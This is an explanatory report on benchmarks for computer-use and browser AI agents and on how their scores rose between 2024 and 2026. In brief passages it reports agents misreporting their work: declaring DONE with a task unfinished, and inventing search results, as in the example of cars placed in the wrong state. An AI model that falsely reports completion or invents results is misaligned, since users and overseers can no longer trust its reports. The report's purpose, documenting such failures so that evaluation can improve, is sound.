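# Benchmarks for AI agents that use computers and browsers: how fast scores have risen and what 80 to 90 percent would mean

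## What does a computer-use agent do, and what does its score count?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out a task by operating software. It clicks, types and scrolls, and sometimes runs code. A person gives it an instruction in ordinary language, such as to add page numbers to a document, and the agent works on a desktop until it reports that it has finished. A browser agent is a computer-use agent that works only inside a web browser. Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* that these agents are appealing because older automation needs a custom-built, often brittle connection to each program, whereas an agent that works through the screen can try almost any software a person can use.

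Researchers compare these agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a method for deciding whether an agent completed each one. The headline score is usually the percentage completed. *OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known benchmark for desktop work, with 369 tasks in programs such as Chrome and the office suite LibreOffice. Interpreting a score on it requires knowing what the agent could see, what it could do, how long it had and how the grading worked.

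### The loop

An agent has two parts. A model, trained on text and usually on images, chooses what to do next. Around the model sits the harness, the software that shows it the screen, passes on its actions, and sets its tools and limits. The two work in a cycle:

1. The harness captures the current screen and sends it to the model, along with the instruction and some record of earlier steps.
2. The model writes a short piece of reasoning and then an action.
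3. The harness carries out the action. On a benchmark it normally does so in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the testers can reset after each task.
4. The harness captures the new screen, and the cycle starts again. It ends when the model outputs a stop signal or when the agent has used up its step budget, the largest number of actions it may take on one task.

Xie and colleagues describe this formally. At step $t$ the computer is in some state $s_t$, which covers everything on it, including files in closed folders and settings in unopened menus. The agent receives only a partial observation $o_t$ of that state. It outputs an action $a_t$, and the computer moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$. At the end of the run, a reward function returns a number between 0 and 1. Because the agent sees only part of the state, it often has to look for information, and it can stop at a screen that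 looks right while the underlying state is wrong.

Observations come in several forms. A screenshot is the closest to what a person sees. An accessibility tree is a text description of the buttons, fields and labels on a screen, made for screen readers. A raw tree can contain millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads), so Xie and colleagues filtered out most of it. After filtering, about 6,000 tokens were enough for 90% of the screens they sampled. Browser agents can also read the web page's code. The form of observation can change the score considerably. GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, scored 5.26% on OSWorld from screenshots alone and 12.17% when it also received the tree. Adding the tree lowered the score of one of Google's Gemini models from 5.80% to 3.48%.

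OSWorld agents act by writing short Python commands. `click(300, 540)` clicks at a point on the screen, `write('text')` types, and `hotkey('ctrl', 'c')` copies. Agents can also choose WAIT, DONE (the task is finished) or FAIL (the task is impossible). Since the commands are code, a model can put several clicks in one action, so a step in one harness may do much more than a step in another.

Step budgets have grown from the 15 steps that Xie and colleagues allowed to 50 and 100 in later runs listed by Steel.dev, whose public leaderboard gathers results that developers report. Runs that fail anyway can use up much of a large budget. Wei and colleagues found that the failed runs of one small agent, EvoCUA-8B, took 2.8 times as many steps as its successful ones, often because the agent repeated an action that had no effect. Developers also change their harnesses. Steel.dev notes that Anthropic,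 the developer of the Claude models, revised its harness by fixing a zoom tool and allowing more text per turn, and that a score from the new version is not directly comparable with older entries. A published score therefore depends on the model, the harness and the step budget, even when a headline mentions only the model.

The model in the loop may be closed or open-weight. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and offers the model through its own service. A customer's harness therefore sends every screenshot to that service, and the developer can log the request, refuse it or cut the customer off. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it without going through its developer. An open-weight model is not necessarily open source, because the developer may keep the training data and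 training code private. OSWorld's environment and baseline agents are public, so a person with a suitable open-weight model and enough computing power can run the whole loop alone.

### One task from start to finish

One of OSWorld's shorter tasks asks the agent to enable "Do Not Track" in Chrome "to enhance my online privacy". Do Not Track makes the browser send websites a request not to collect data about the visitor. According to Google's help page *Turn "Do Not Track" on or off*, the setting is off by default, so the agent has to turn it on.

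Before the agent begins, the benchmark has to put the computer into a known state. According to the OSWorld documentation, each task is a small file containing the instruction, the commands that prepare the computer, and a description of how to check the result. For a Chrome task, the commands typically launch the browser and open a connection that lets the benchmark inspect it later.

The harness then sends the model a screenshot and the instruction. *Lite.OSWorld v1*, a dataset from the project cua-lite, contains recordings of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 working on reworded versions of this task. They begin the same way, and the model responds with a passage of reasoning followed by actions. The dataset stores click positions on a scale from 0 to 1,000, so on a screen 1,920 pixels wide, a harness has to convert a horizontal position of 500 to pixel 960 before it can move the mouse.

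The route on Google's help page takes five clicks. The model clicks the "More" menu at the top right of the window, and the next screenshot shows the menu open. It then clicks "Settings", "Privacy and security" and "Third-party cookies". The fifth click turns on a switch labelled 'Send a "Do not track" request with your browsing traffic'. After another screenshot shows the switch on, the model outputs DONE. This task is about the usual length for OSWorld, where the median task takes six basic actions, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI.

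An agent can fail even a task this short. It may miss the switch and click a neighbouring one. Xie and colleagues examined 550 failed runs in 2024 and found inaccurate clicks in more than three quarters of them. The agent may also keep opening the wrong menus until its budget runs out, or output DONE with the switch still off. Wei and colleagues saw that last failure in a sizable share of small agents' failed runs. A benchmark therefore cannot rely on the agent's own report of the result.

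A checker is a program that inspects the final state of files, settings or websites to determine whether the agent did the task. Here it checks the Do Not Track setting in Chrome. The agent scores 1 if the setting is on and 0 otherwise. Epoch AI points out that OSWorld grades the final state and ignores the steps in between, so an agent that saved a few clicks by typing the settings page's address into the address bar would get the same score.

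An agent that turned on the setting but also deleted the user's bookmarks would probably earn that point too. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their checkers do little to catch unnecessary or damaging actions, and that they found no efficient way to detect side effects. The checker also awards the point whether or not the setting improves the user's privacy. According to Google's help page, most websites, including Google's own, do not change their behaviour when they receive a Do Not Track request.

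### Checkers and model judges

Most checkers do more than read one setting. In one example from the OSWorld documentation, the agent must save a web page as a PDF on the desktop, with no margins. One function fetches the agent's file from the virtual machine, another makes a reference PDF from the same web address, and a third compares the two. If a task has several acceptable outcomes, its file can list them all and accept any match. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 different evaluation functions and spent about two hours per task developing and examining the check.

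Thirty of the 369 tasks are deliberately impossible, usually because the instruction asks for a feature the program lacks, and the agent passes these by answering FAIL. An agent that did nothing but answer FAIL to every task would therefore score 8.1%, compared with 12.24% for the best agent in the original paper.

Some tasks have results that a program can't easily check. The agent may have had to compare hotels on a live website whose contents change daily, or draft a reply to a complaint, which could be worded in many acceptable ways. Benchmarks with such tasks often use a model judge, a language model that decides from screenshots and logs whether the agent did the task. Wei and colleagues use a similar method to catch runs that are going wrong. At intervals, they give a stronger model the instruction, the recent reasoning and actions, and two screenshots, and ask whether the agent is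 making progress and whether the screen matches what the user wanted. A benchmark's judge uses the same sort of evidence, but after the run has ended.

A model judge takes much less work to set up for a new task than a checker does, and it can accept a good solution that nobody foresaw. But it has only observations to go on, while a checker can read the system's state. If an agent edits a document and never saves it, the last screenshot may look perfect, and only a program that opens the file will find the old text. Both judges and checkers can pass a failed attempt or fail a successful one, and a checker's mistakes come from the people who wrote it.

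### Success rate and partial score

The same set of runs can produce two quite different scores. The success rate, also called binary completion, is the share of tasks the agent completes in full. A partial score is the average share of a task's checkpoints that the agent meets. If task $i$ has $k_i$ checkpoints and the agent meets $m_i$ of them, the partial score over $n$ tasks is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i m_i/k_i$, while the success rate is the share of tasks for which $m_i = k_i$.

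Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks with ten checkpoints each. For a task such as filing an expense claim, the checkpoints include opening the right form, entering the date and attaching the receipt, and the last is submitting the claim. Agent A meets the first nine checkpoints on every task but always misses the last, so its partial score is 90% and its success rate is 0%. Agent B completes 60 tasks and meets no checkpoints on the other 40, so it scores 60% on both measures. An office worker who checks every draft and presses "submit" might well prefer A. Someone who leaves the agent running overnight would be better off with B, because A completes no tasks.

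OSWorld's scores are success rates that include a small amount of partial credit, because its reward function can return a fraction when an agent achieves part of a task. In the original results, for example, an early model, Mixtral-8x7B, scored 0.09% on the 101 tasks that involve several programs, less than the 0.99% that a single completed task would have given.

### How exact a score is

A benchmark samples a small number of tasks from all those that people might set, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures how large that difference typically is. Suppose an agent would complete a share $p$ of all tasks of the relevant kind. Each task in the benchmark then counts as 1 with probability $p$ and as 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of $p(1-p)$. Averaging over $n$ independent tasks divides the variance by $n$, and the square root of the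 result is the standard error:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Many OSWorld results cover 361 tasks because the project page allows testers to leave out eight that depend on Google Drive. For a score of 85% on 361 tasks, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15 / 361} \approx 0.019$, or 1.9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, about 3.7 points, so it runs from roughly 81% to 89%. For a score of 20.6% on 108 tasks, the standard error is about 3.9 points and the interval runs from about 13% to 28%.

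A lead of one or two points between two agents near 85% is therefore weak evidence that the leader would do better on other tasks. The evidence is somewhat stronger than the separate intervals imply, because both agents tried the same tasks. If they mostly fail on the same ones, the chance selection of easier or harder tasks affects both scores alike and partly cancels out when they are compared. The formula also treats the tasks as a random sample, but Xie and colleagues chose them by hand from forums, tutorials and their own ideas, so the interval doesn't account for kinds of work they left out.

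The standard error covers only the uncertainty from sampling tasks. The score can also change when the same agent repeats the same 361 tasks, because models usually choose their words with some randomness and live websites change between attempts. Some developers therefore report an average over four or five runs, as the notes on Steel.dev's leaderboard show. Averaging reduces the variation between runs, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty from testing only those 361 tasks.

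Two agents with the same score can differ in whether they fail the same tasks on every run. One might always complete the same 307 tasks and fail the same 54. Another might have an 85% chance on each task, so that it fails a different set each time. Both score about 85%, with the same standard error of 1.9 points. A user can learn which jobs not to give the first agent, but has to check everything the second one does.

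## Which benchmarks test desktop and browser work, and how were they built?

Most published scores for computer-use agents come from five benchmarks. OSWorld tests agents on desktop tasks. WebArena, WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web test them on website tasks, and BrowseComp tests whether they can find obscure facts online. An agent can do well on one benchmark and badly on another because they differ in who wrote the tasks, what the agent operates, and who or what decides whether it succeeded.

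### OSWorld: a Linux desktop

Xie and colleagues wanted tasks that people had needed help with. They searched question-and-answer forums, how-to sites, software manuals, video courses and short clips on TikTok and YouTube, and used views and votes to judge popularity. These sources contained few tasks that involve several programs, so the team devised many of those tasks itself. It also took 84 tasks from older benchmarks. Nine computer science students together spent about 1,800 hours on the work over three months.

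OSWorld's tasks run on Ubuntu, a free version of the Linux operating system. In 2023 only about 3% of desktop computers ran Linux, while about 70% ran Windows. But licensing makes it hard to distribute a ready-made Windows or macOS machine, whereas anyone may copy Ubuntu and its free programs. Agents therefore edit spreadsheets in LibreOffice instead of Microsoft Excel. Of the 369 tasks, 117 use a single LibreOffice program and 46 use only Chrome. Another 101 involve several programs, and the rest cover email, video, image editing, code editing and the operating system itself.

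Many tasks start partway through a piece of work, with a file open or a window already moved, because that is often when people ask for help. In one, a user of LibreOffice's presentation program has closed the panel that lists the slides and writes "idk how to get it back please help". In another, a user wants an email folder called "Promotions" and a filter that moves every incoming message with "discount" in its subject into it. A checker can grade the email task by reading the email program's configuration files after the run.

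The human baseline comes from computer science students who had basic software skills but had not seen the tasks or used the programs before. They completed 267 of the 369 tasks (72.36%). The median task took them 112 seconds, although a fair number took 15 minutes or more. Their success rate stayed between 70% and 75% for all five types of program that Xie and colleagues compared. People who use LibreOffice every day might well have done better.

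*Windows Agent Arena* (2024) adapted OSWorld's framework to Windows and has 154 tasks, according to *Agent S* (2024). AndroidWorld tests agents on phone tasks in a real mobile operating system.

### The 2025 repair and the official leaderboard

Other groups found faults in OSWorld once they began running it. By July 2025 the maintainers had received more than 300 pieces of feedback, many from AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and Moonshot AI. About ten people spent roughly two months working through the feedback, according to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). They corrected the existing tasks and released them as OSWorld-Verified, which replaced the original version.

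Some faults came from live websites, which a number of the Chrome tasks use. Speedtest.net removed a data export button that one task depended on. The car rental site Budget.com began showing a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors. Booking tasks stopped working when their dates passed.

Other faults were in the benchmark itself. One task asks the agent to copy a screenshot into a document at the cursor. The set-up script pressed the down key eight times to put the cursor on the ninth line, but if the word processor had not finished loading, the cursor started in the wrong place. Some instructions had two reasonable readings, such as whether to resize an image or only one layer of it. Some checkers rejected correct work, including spreadsheet formulas that differed from the expected ones but gave the same result. The original team had also labelled a few tasks impossible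 that agents later completed. For example, an agent could change the background of the code editor VS Code by installing an extension that the team had not thought of.

XLANG Lab mostly changed the checkers and left the instructions alone, to keep new scores as close as possible to the old scale. The revised checkers accept more than one solution, allow slight differences in colour and give partial credit for some documents. The team also extended the time window for booking tasks from four months to more than eight, swapped some heavily guarded websites for similar ones and marked the tasks most likely to break again. Xie and colleagues still ask testers to compare new runs only with results from the new version.

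The repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, can also run on Amazon's cloud service, with up to 50 virtual machines at once, and finish within an hour. Testers previously ran the virtual machines on their own computers, where a full evaluation could take more than ten hours. Slow computers could also affect the result, because a program that took a minute to open could leave an agent looking at an empty screen.

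Anyone can still run OSWorld privately and publish the score. XLANG Lab complained that this had made scores hard to compare, since testers kept their own versions of the environment and some even modified tasks to score higher. Its answer was an official leaderboard with two ways to get a result onto it:

- A developer can arrange for the maintainers to run the agent themselves. The developer has to let them publish the agent's code and a report explaining how it works, but the model can stay private behind the developer's own service.
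- A "trusted institution" can run the agent itself and send the maintainers its monitoring data and the records of its runs.

The maintainers may therefore have reproduced a "verified" score themselves or only looked at somebody else's records. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official board, had a top score of 90.2% in August 2026. The entries it lists differ in step budget, number of runs, and whether the agent used the accessibility tree, wrote code or made several attempts. In June 2026 the maintainers also released OSWorld 2.0, a separate benchmark of 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page.

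### WebArena: copies of websites

For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built their own websites instead of using live ones. They reviewed about 200 examples from their own browsing histories and chose the four most prominent kinds of site: an online shop, a discussion forum, a platform where programmers share code, and a back-office site for managing an online store. They built working versions from open-source software and filled them with data sampled from real sites. They also included a map, a calculator, a notepad and a copy of the English Wikipedia. Testers can run all of it on their own machines and reset it to the same starting point at any time.

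The user accounts come with histories. For instance, an agent can look up when "I" last bought shampoo because the account it uses has past orders.

The researchers wrote the tasks themselves. Each had to require more than one or two actions, and they encouraged one another to add an unusual requirement, such as creating a forum account identical to the user's account on the programming site. They wrote 241 templates with blanks, then filled the blanks in different ways to produce 812 tasks.

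Building tasks from templates affects the precision of a WebArena score, because the standard error formula treats every task as independent. If an agent always passed or failed every version of a template together, the 812 tasks would carry only about as much information as 241 independent ones, and the standard error would be about $\sqrt{812/241} \approx 1.8$ times as large as the formula gives. The true factor is probably smaller, because versions of a template can differ a lot in difficulty. For example, "Fork metaseq" requires the agent to copy one code project, while "Fork all repos from Facebook" requires it to copy many. Zhou and colleagues looked at 61 templates and found that GPT-4 completed every version of only four.

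The grading depends on what the task should produce. For a question, the checker compares the agent's answer with one the researchers prepared. Some answers must match exactly, others only have to contain certain words, and where many phrasings would be correct, the checker uses GPT-4 to determine whether the meaning is the same. In one task, the agent must name the customer with the most cancellations. The answer must be exactly "Samantha Jones", so a full sentence would fail.

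For a task that changes something on the website, a program inspects the site. Another task is to post a question asking "whether I need a car in NYC". The checker finds the newest post, confirms that it is in the New York forum and looks for the words "a car in NYC" in the text. Some WebArena tasks are impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop does not display, and the agent passes by replying that the task can't be done. A later project, *WebArena Verified*, audited all 812 tasks and replaced the check for whether a text contains certain words with a stricter comparison.

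For the human baseline, five computer science graduate students attempted 170 tasks, each from a different template. They completed 133 (78.24%) and took an average of 110 seconds per task. Half of their failures came from misreading the request, giving only part of the answer or leaving a form partly filled in. A typical mistake was reporting travel distance when the task asked for travel time.

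While building OSWorld, Xie and colleagues gave 100 WebArena tasks to a second group of students under the same conditions as their own tasks. These students completed 88%, about ten points more than the first group. The gap is roughly twice its standard error, so the choice of tasks probably does not explain all of it. Different testers or instructions may account for the rest. The median OSWorld task took the second group three times as long as the median WebArena task.

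### WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web: live websites

In *WebVoyager*, He, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested agents on 15 live websites, including Amazon, Booking, BBC News, GitHub and Google Flights. They used the name WebVoyager for both the benchmark and the agent they built to try it.

A language model drafted most of the tasks. The researchers adapted a few from Mind2Web, an older collection of web tasks, and prompted GPT-4 Turbo to write about 100 more in the same style. They checked these by hand and rewrote the weak ones, then used the enlarged pool as examples for further rounds. The final set has 643 tasks, with at least 40 for each site. In one, the agent must find the cost of a two-year protection plan for a PlayStation 4 on Amazon. In another, it must find an iPad cover on Apple's website and name the pickup shop closest to a Los Angeles postcode.

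Only 22.3% of the tasks have answers stable enough to list in advance. The others are open-ended, have many right answers or depend on information that changes, such as the price of a flight. For their main results, He and colleagues therefore had people judge from each run's screenshots and actions whether it had succeeded. They also tried GPT-4V as a cheaper judge. Given the task, the agent's answer and the screenshots from the whole run, its verdicts matched the human ones 85.3% of the time.

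Developers who test on WebVoyager today may use a different judge or leave out tasks that no longer work. According to Steel's leaderboard, one company removed 41 of the 643 tasks. So two WebVoyager scores may come from somewhat different tests.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) argued in *An Illusion of Progress?* that WebVoyager was also too easy. They built a crude agent that typed one query into Google, opened a result and looked for the answer there, without doing anything else on the website. It completed 51 of 100 WebVoyager tasks, so an agent could evidently pass many of them without being good at using websites.

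Their replacement, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 live sites. They first checked 650 tasks from the original Mind2Web, which crowdworkers had helped to write, and found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated solutions. They kept 167 of the original tasks, rewrote another 24, took 34 from an offshoot called Mind2Web-Live, and wrote 75 new ones for popular websites. One task is to search the department store Macy's for boys' infant pyjamas below $40. Another is to find the top-rated hotel in Manhattan for four guests and work out the fastest public transport from there to LaGuardia airport.

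The difficulty level of a task depends on how many steps a human annotator needed:

- Easy tasks took up to 5 steps. There are 83 of them.
- Medium tasks took 6 to 10 steps. There are 143.
- Hard tasks took 11 steps or more. There are 74.

On a sample of 100 of these tasks, the crude search agent completed 22%, including nearly half of the easy ones but only 3% of the hard ones. The OSU NLP Group, the Ohio State University team that runs the leaderboard, also requires agents to start from the website named in the task rather than Google. Otherwise an agent could pick an easier website with the same information.

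People and an AI model both grade runs on Online-Mind2Web, and the leaderboard lists their scores separately. In the original study, at least two people graded every run and a third settled disagreements. The automated judge, WebJudge, first uses a model to list the requirements stated in the task. The model then rates each screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance, and WebJudge keeps those that score 3 or more, because a long run can produce more screenshots than a model can usefully read at once. Finally, the model uses the requirements, the selected screenshots and the list of actions to decide whether the run succeeded. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the model, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs.

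WebJudge's instructions are strict about search filters. If the user asked for items from $25 to $200 and the agent set the filter to $0 to $200, the run fails, even if the items on the screen cost the right amount. WebJudge also ignores the agent's closing message, because Xue and colleagues found that agents sometimes invent results. One agent reported cars for sale near a town in Michigan when the cars were in Wisconsin and California, and a judge that relied on the message could have accepted it. But ignoring the message means an agent could open the right page, misreport what it says and still pass.

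A score of 90% on WebVoyager or Online-Mind2Web means that a judge accepted nine runs in ten. Neither benchmark has a human baseline showing how many tasks ordinary people would complete under the same conditions.

### BrowseComp: facts that are hard to find

OpenAI's BrowseComp has 1,266 questions on subjects such as history, science, politics and entertainment. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), human writers had to make each question hard to solve, with a short answer that a person could easily check. They also confirmed that several OpenAI systems of the time, including ChatGPT with browsing and an early version of Deep Research, could not answer the questions.

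Two invented examples are "Which novelist was born in a port town in the 1890s, trained as a vet and had a play cancelled on its opening night?" and "Which bridge closed after a flood and later appeared on a stamp designed by a pupil of its engineer?" Such a question is easy to write by starting from the answer and listing details about it, and a proposed answer is easy to check against those details. Finding the answer from the details is harder, because each clue on its own fits too many people or bridges to be much use as a search query.

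BrowseComp questions lose their value as a test if they circulate with their answers, because a model could learn the answers in training or find them by searching. OpenAI therefore released the benchmark with guidance on preventing leaks.

BrowseComp mainly tests web research. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes the work as piecing together evidence scattered over many websites. An agent has to rephrase its searches, drop leads that go nowhere and keep going for a long time. Steel reports that one of Anthropic's results used web search, a tool for fetching pages, and the ability to write and run code. A system with those tools could answer the questions without choosing a date from a calendar or filling in a form, which are routine tasks in the other web benchmarks. A high BrowseComp score is therefore weak evidence that an agent could book a train ticket.

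The result also depends on how much computing the developer will pay for. One of OpenAI's entries on Steel's board used four agents in parallel. University groups often can't afford a single ordinary run through all the questions, so *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* used a subset of 120. Human success rates on BrowseComp would not be comparable with the baselines for OSWorld and WebArena, because BrowseComp's questions were chosen to be hard, while the other two benchmarks are meant to represent everyday work.

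### Live sites against copies

A copied website gives every agent the same test. Its pages don't change between runs, so a researcher in 2026 can repeat an experiment from 2023. Zhou and colleagues chose copies for this reason, and because a live site may show a CAPTCHA to one agent and not to another. Grading can also be more exact, because the tester controls the site's database and a checker can look there to see whether an order exists. Agents can also safely place orders and delete reviews, which would cause trouble on a real site such as Amazon if repeated over thousands of test runs. One WebArena task, for example, is to delete a scammer's product reviews.

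The main drawback of using copied websites is the lack of variety. Copying a modern website in full takes so much work that a benchmark can include only a few, and developers may end up tuning their agents to those few. Copies also leave out much of what makes the real web awkward, such as floating advertisements, pop-up windows and constant updates, which He and colleagues think an agent should be able to handle.

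The original Mind2Web used saved pages, a kind of copy that is easier to make. It stored only the real pages along the route that a human annotator took, so if the agent tries another sensible route, the benchmark has no page to show it.

Live websites provide variety, but the tasks go out of date. Mind2Web appeared in 2023, and by the spring of 2025 nearly half of the tasks that Xue and colleagues checked had become unusable or had outdated solutions. They promise to replace broken tasks in Online-Mind2Web with others of similar difficulty. This keeps the benchmark usable, but scores from different years may cover different tasks. When an agent fails on a live site, the tester also has to find out whether the agent made a mistake or the site changed.

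OSWorld combines fixed and live environments. Most of its tasks use files and programs that stay the same inside the virtual machine, but some of its Chrome tasks depend on live sites. Much of the 2025 repair dealt with those sites, and XLANG Lab has been building simulated pages to replace the least reliable ones.

Benchmarks that use live websites also have to deal with sites that block automated visitors. Xue and colleagues removed tasks on sites with strong protection against bots, and He and colleagues left out sites that require a login or a CAPTCHA. XLANG Lab replaced some guarded sites and reached others through proxies, which are relay servers that make a request appear to come from a different address. These choices are reasonable for measuring how well an agent can use a page once it gets there, but they mean that scores on live sites come mostly from websites that don't block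 the agent. Someone who runs an agent at home would also encounter the excluded sites, and the published success rates do not show how often those sites would block it.

### The five designs compared

| Benchmark | Where the agent works | Tasks | Origin of the tasks | Grading | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Ubuntu desktop, with some live sites | 369, or 361 without Google Drive | Forums, tutorials, older benchmarks and the researchers' own ideas | Checkers | 72.36% |
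| WebArena | Self-hosted copies of websites | 812, from 241 templates | The researchers | Checkers, with GPT-4 for some answers | 78.24% |
| WebVoyager | 15 live sites | 643 | Mostly GPT-4 Turbo, with human checks | People or a model judge | None |
| Online-Mind2Web | 136 live sites | 300, in three difficulty levels | Mostly older crowdsourced tasks, with 75 new ones | People or a model judge | None |
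| BrowseComp | The open web, often through search tools | 1,266 questions | Human question writers | Comparison with a short answer | Not comparable |

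## How fast have the scores risen?

In April 2024 the best agent that Xie and colleagues tested completed 12.24% of OSWorld's tasks. By the summer of 2026 the best agents completed between 85% and 90%, and scores on the website benchmarks had risen about as much. How fast this progress seems depends partly on the unit used to measure it. Because scores can't exceed 100%, gains in percentage points must eventually shrink, even if agents keep improving at the same pace.

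### OSWorld from 2024 to 2026

| Date | System | Score | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4, reading the accessibility tree | 12.24% | Benchmark team |
| January 2025 | Operator, OpenAI's first browser agent | 38.1% | Developer |
| August 2025 | CoACT-1 | 60.8% | Official board |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4% | Developer |
| December 2025 | Agent S3, keeping the best of ten attempts | 72.6% | Official board |
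| February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5% | Developer |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | Developer |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% | Developer |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 85.0% | Developer |
| July 2026 | Intelligence Indeed's agent | 90.2% | Official board |

The first two scores are from the original test, and the rest are from the version repaired in July 2025. The table also mixes single models with agent frameworks. The Claude and GPT entries are single models in a fairly plain harness, while CoACT-1, Agent S3 and the Intelligence Indeed agent are frameworks whose elaborate harnesses divide up the work, run code or make several attempts.

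Scores from the official leaderboard's own tests are close to those that developers report for the same models. The copy of the leaderboard that Yutori maintains lists Sonnet 4.5 at 62.9%, Sonnet 4.6 at 72.1% and Fable 5 at 86.0%, all within 1.5 points of Anthropic's figures.

Anthropic's models account for much of the rise. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that its Sonnet models had gone from under 15% to 72.5% on OSWorld, according to CalcSnippets' *Claude's Computer Use Jump to 72.5 Percent on OSWorld*. Opus 4.8 followed three months later, and gentic.news' *Claude Opus 4.8* lists it at 83.4%. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, according to Apidog's *Claude Fable 5 Benchmarks*.

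It is hard to say exactly when agents passed the human baseline of 72.36%. Agent S3 exceeded it by 0.2 points in December 2025, and Sonnet 4.6 by 0.1 points in February 2026. Future Humanism (2026) called GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released on 5 March, the first general-purpose model to score above people. But the standard error of a score near 73% is about 2.3 points, and the human figure has a similar one, so none of these leads can be distinguished from a tie. Opus 4.8's 11-point lead is clearly larger than this error, so agents passed the baseline sometime between the end of 2025 and May 2026. The comparison is also inexact because the people took the original test, before it was repaired.

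The gains have been uneven across types of task. The local news report *中国智能体登顶OSWorld 90.2%成功率拿下双项冠军* (赵, 2026) gives some of the scores by task type for the 90.2% agent, which comes from a company in Zhejiang, China. The agent completed all 24 operating-system tasks and 24 of the 26 image-editing tasks, but scored only 78.8% on the 93 tasks that involve several programs. A year earlier, CoACT-1 had scored 75%, 65% and 48% on the same three groups. The tasks with several programs make up only a quarter of the test but account for about 20 of the roughly 35 tasks' worth of points that the newer agent lost.

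The series mostly stops there because developers have changed tests. The results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* omits OSWorld-Verified and compares the model with GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon on OSWorld 2.1, an update of OSWorld 2.0. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports computer-use results on OSWorld 2.0, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises further improvement in computer use. These results can't extend the series because Epoch AI treats OSWorld 2.0 as a separate and harder benchmark.

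### Websites and web research

| Benchmark | Early score | Later score | Highest score found |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 14.4% (GPT-4, 2023) | 58.1% (Operator, January 2025) | 80.4% (cotomi Act) |
| WebVoyager | 59.1% (the original agent, January 2024) | 87% (Operator, January 2025) | 98.5% (Alumnium, by March 2026) |
| Online-Mind2Web | about 30% (most agents, spring 2025) | 61.3% (Operator, spring 2025) | 97.0% (Browser Use Cloud, 2026) |
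| BrowseComp | 1.9% (GPT-4o with browsing, April 2025) | 54.9% (GPT-5, August 2025) | 93.3% (Claude Mythos 5, several agents, 2026) |

Scores on WebArena have risen most slowly, even though it is the oldest of the four benchmarks. The highest score Steel lists is 74.3%, for WebTactix, an agent that runs on a DeepSeek model. NEC, a Japanese technology company, has reported 80.4% for its agent cotomi Act. That is two points above WebArena's first human baseline but well below the 88% that the second group of students scored.

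On Online-Mind2Web, Operator scored twice as high as most of its rivals in the original study. Judging by the other agents alone would have underestimated the progress of browser agents by a year. The later rise from 61.3% to 97.0% is harder to interpret because the benchmark accepts both human and automated grading, and a small difference in strictness matters a lot when an agent fails only nine of 300 tasks.

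BrowseComp scores rose from 1.9% to above 90% in little over a year, apparently the steepest rise of all, but much of that is due to the starting point. The 1.9% was scored by GPT-4o with a browsing tool. In the same month, OpenAI's Deep Research, a system trained for long web searches, scored 51.5% on the same questions, so the early jump was between two systems that already existed.

OpenAI's general models are a fairer series to compare. Steel lists GPT-5 at 54.9%, GPT-5.2 at 65.8%, GPT-5.4 at 82.7%, GPT-5.5 at 84.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 90.4%. GPT-6 Astra then scored 91.5%, according to OpenAI. The benchmark has 1,266 questions, so the standard error at this level is about 0.8 points, and the last gain of 1.1 points could easily be chance. Using several agents at once produced a larger gain for Claude Mythos 5, which scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as a team.

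Several of these tests are now close to saturation, where top scores are so near the highest attainable that a benchmark no longer separates systems. *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes an attempt by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, to build a new benchmark. The company wrote 52 tasks in the browser versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, and allowed agents only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%. The company found no fair way to make the tasks harder that still separated the best models on browser use, so it published its findings instead of a benchmark.

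### Stating a rate near the ceiling

OSWorld scores rose from 12.24% in April 2024 to 85% in June 2026, an average of 2.8 percentage points a month. That pace cannot continue, because scores would pass 100% before the end of 2026. Equal gains in percentage points also don't reduce failures by the same proportion. A rise from 50% to 53% cuts failures by 6%, while a rise from 95% to 98% cuts them by 60%.

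Progress can also be measured by counting failures. The failure rate fell from 87.76% to 15% over 26 months, a factor of 5.85, which means it halved about every 10 months on average. This measure suits someone who has to find and fix an agent's mistakes. It is less useful for the early period, because raising the success rate from 2% to 12% barely changes the failure rate but means the agent can do six times as many tasks.

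The odds of success treat both ends alike. If an agent completes a share $p$ of tasks, its odds are

$$o = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

so 50% corresponds to odds of 1, 90% to odds of 9 and 95% to odds of 19. If the odds go from $o_0$ to $o_1$ in $t$ months, the time they take to double is

$$T = \frac{t \ln 2}{\ln(o_1/o_0)}$$

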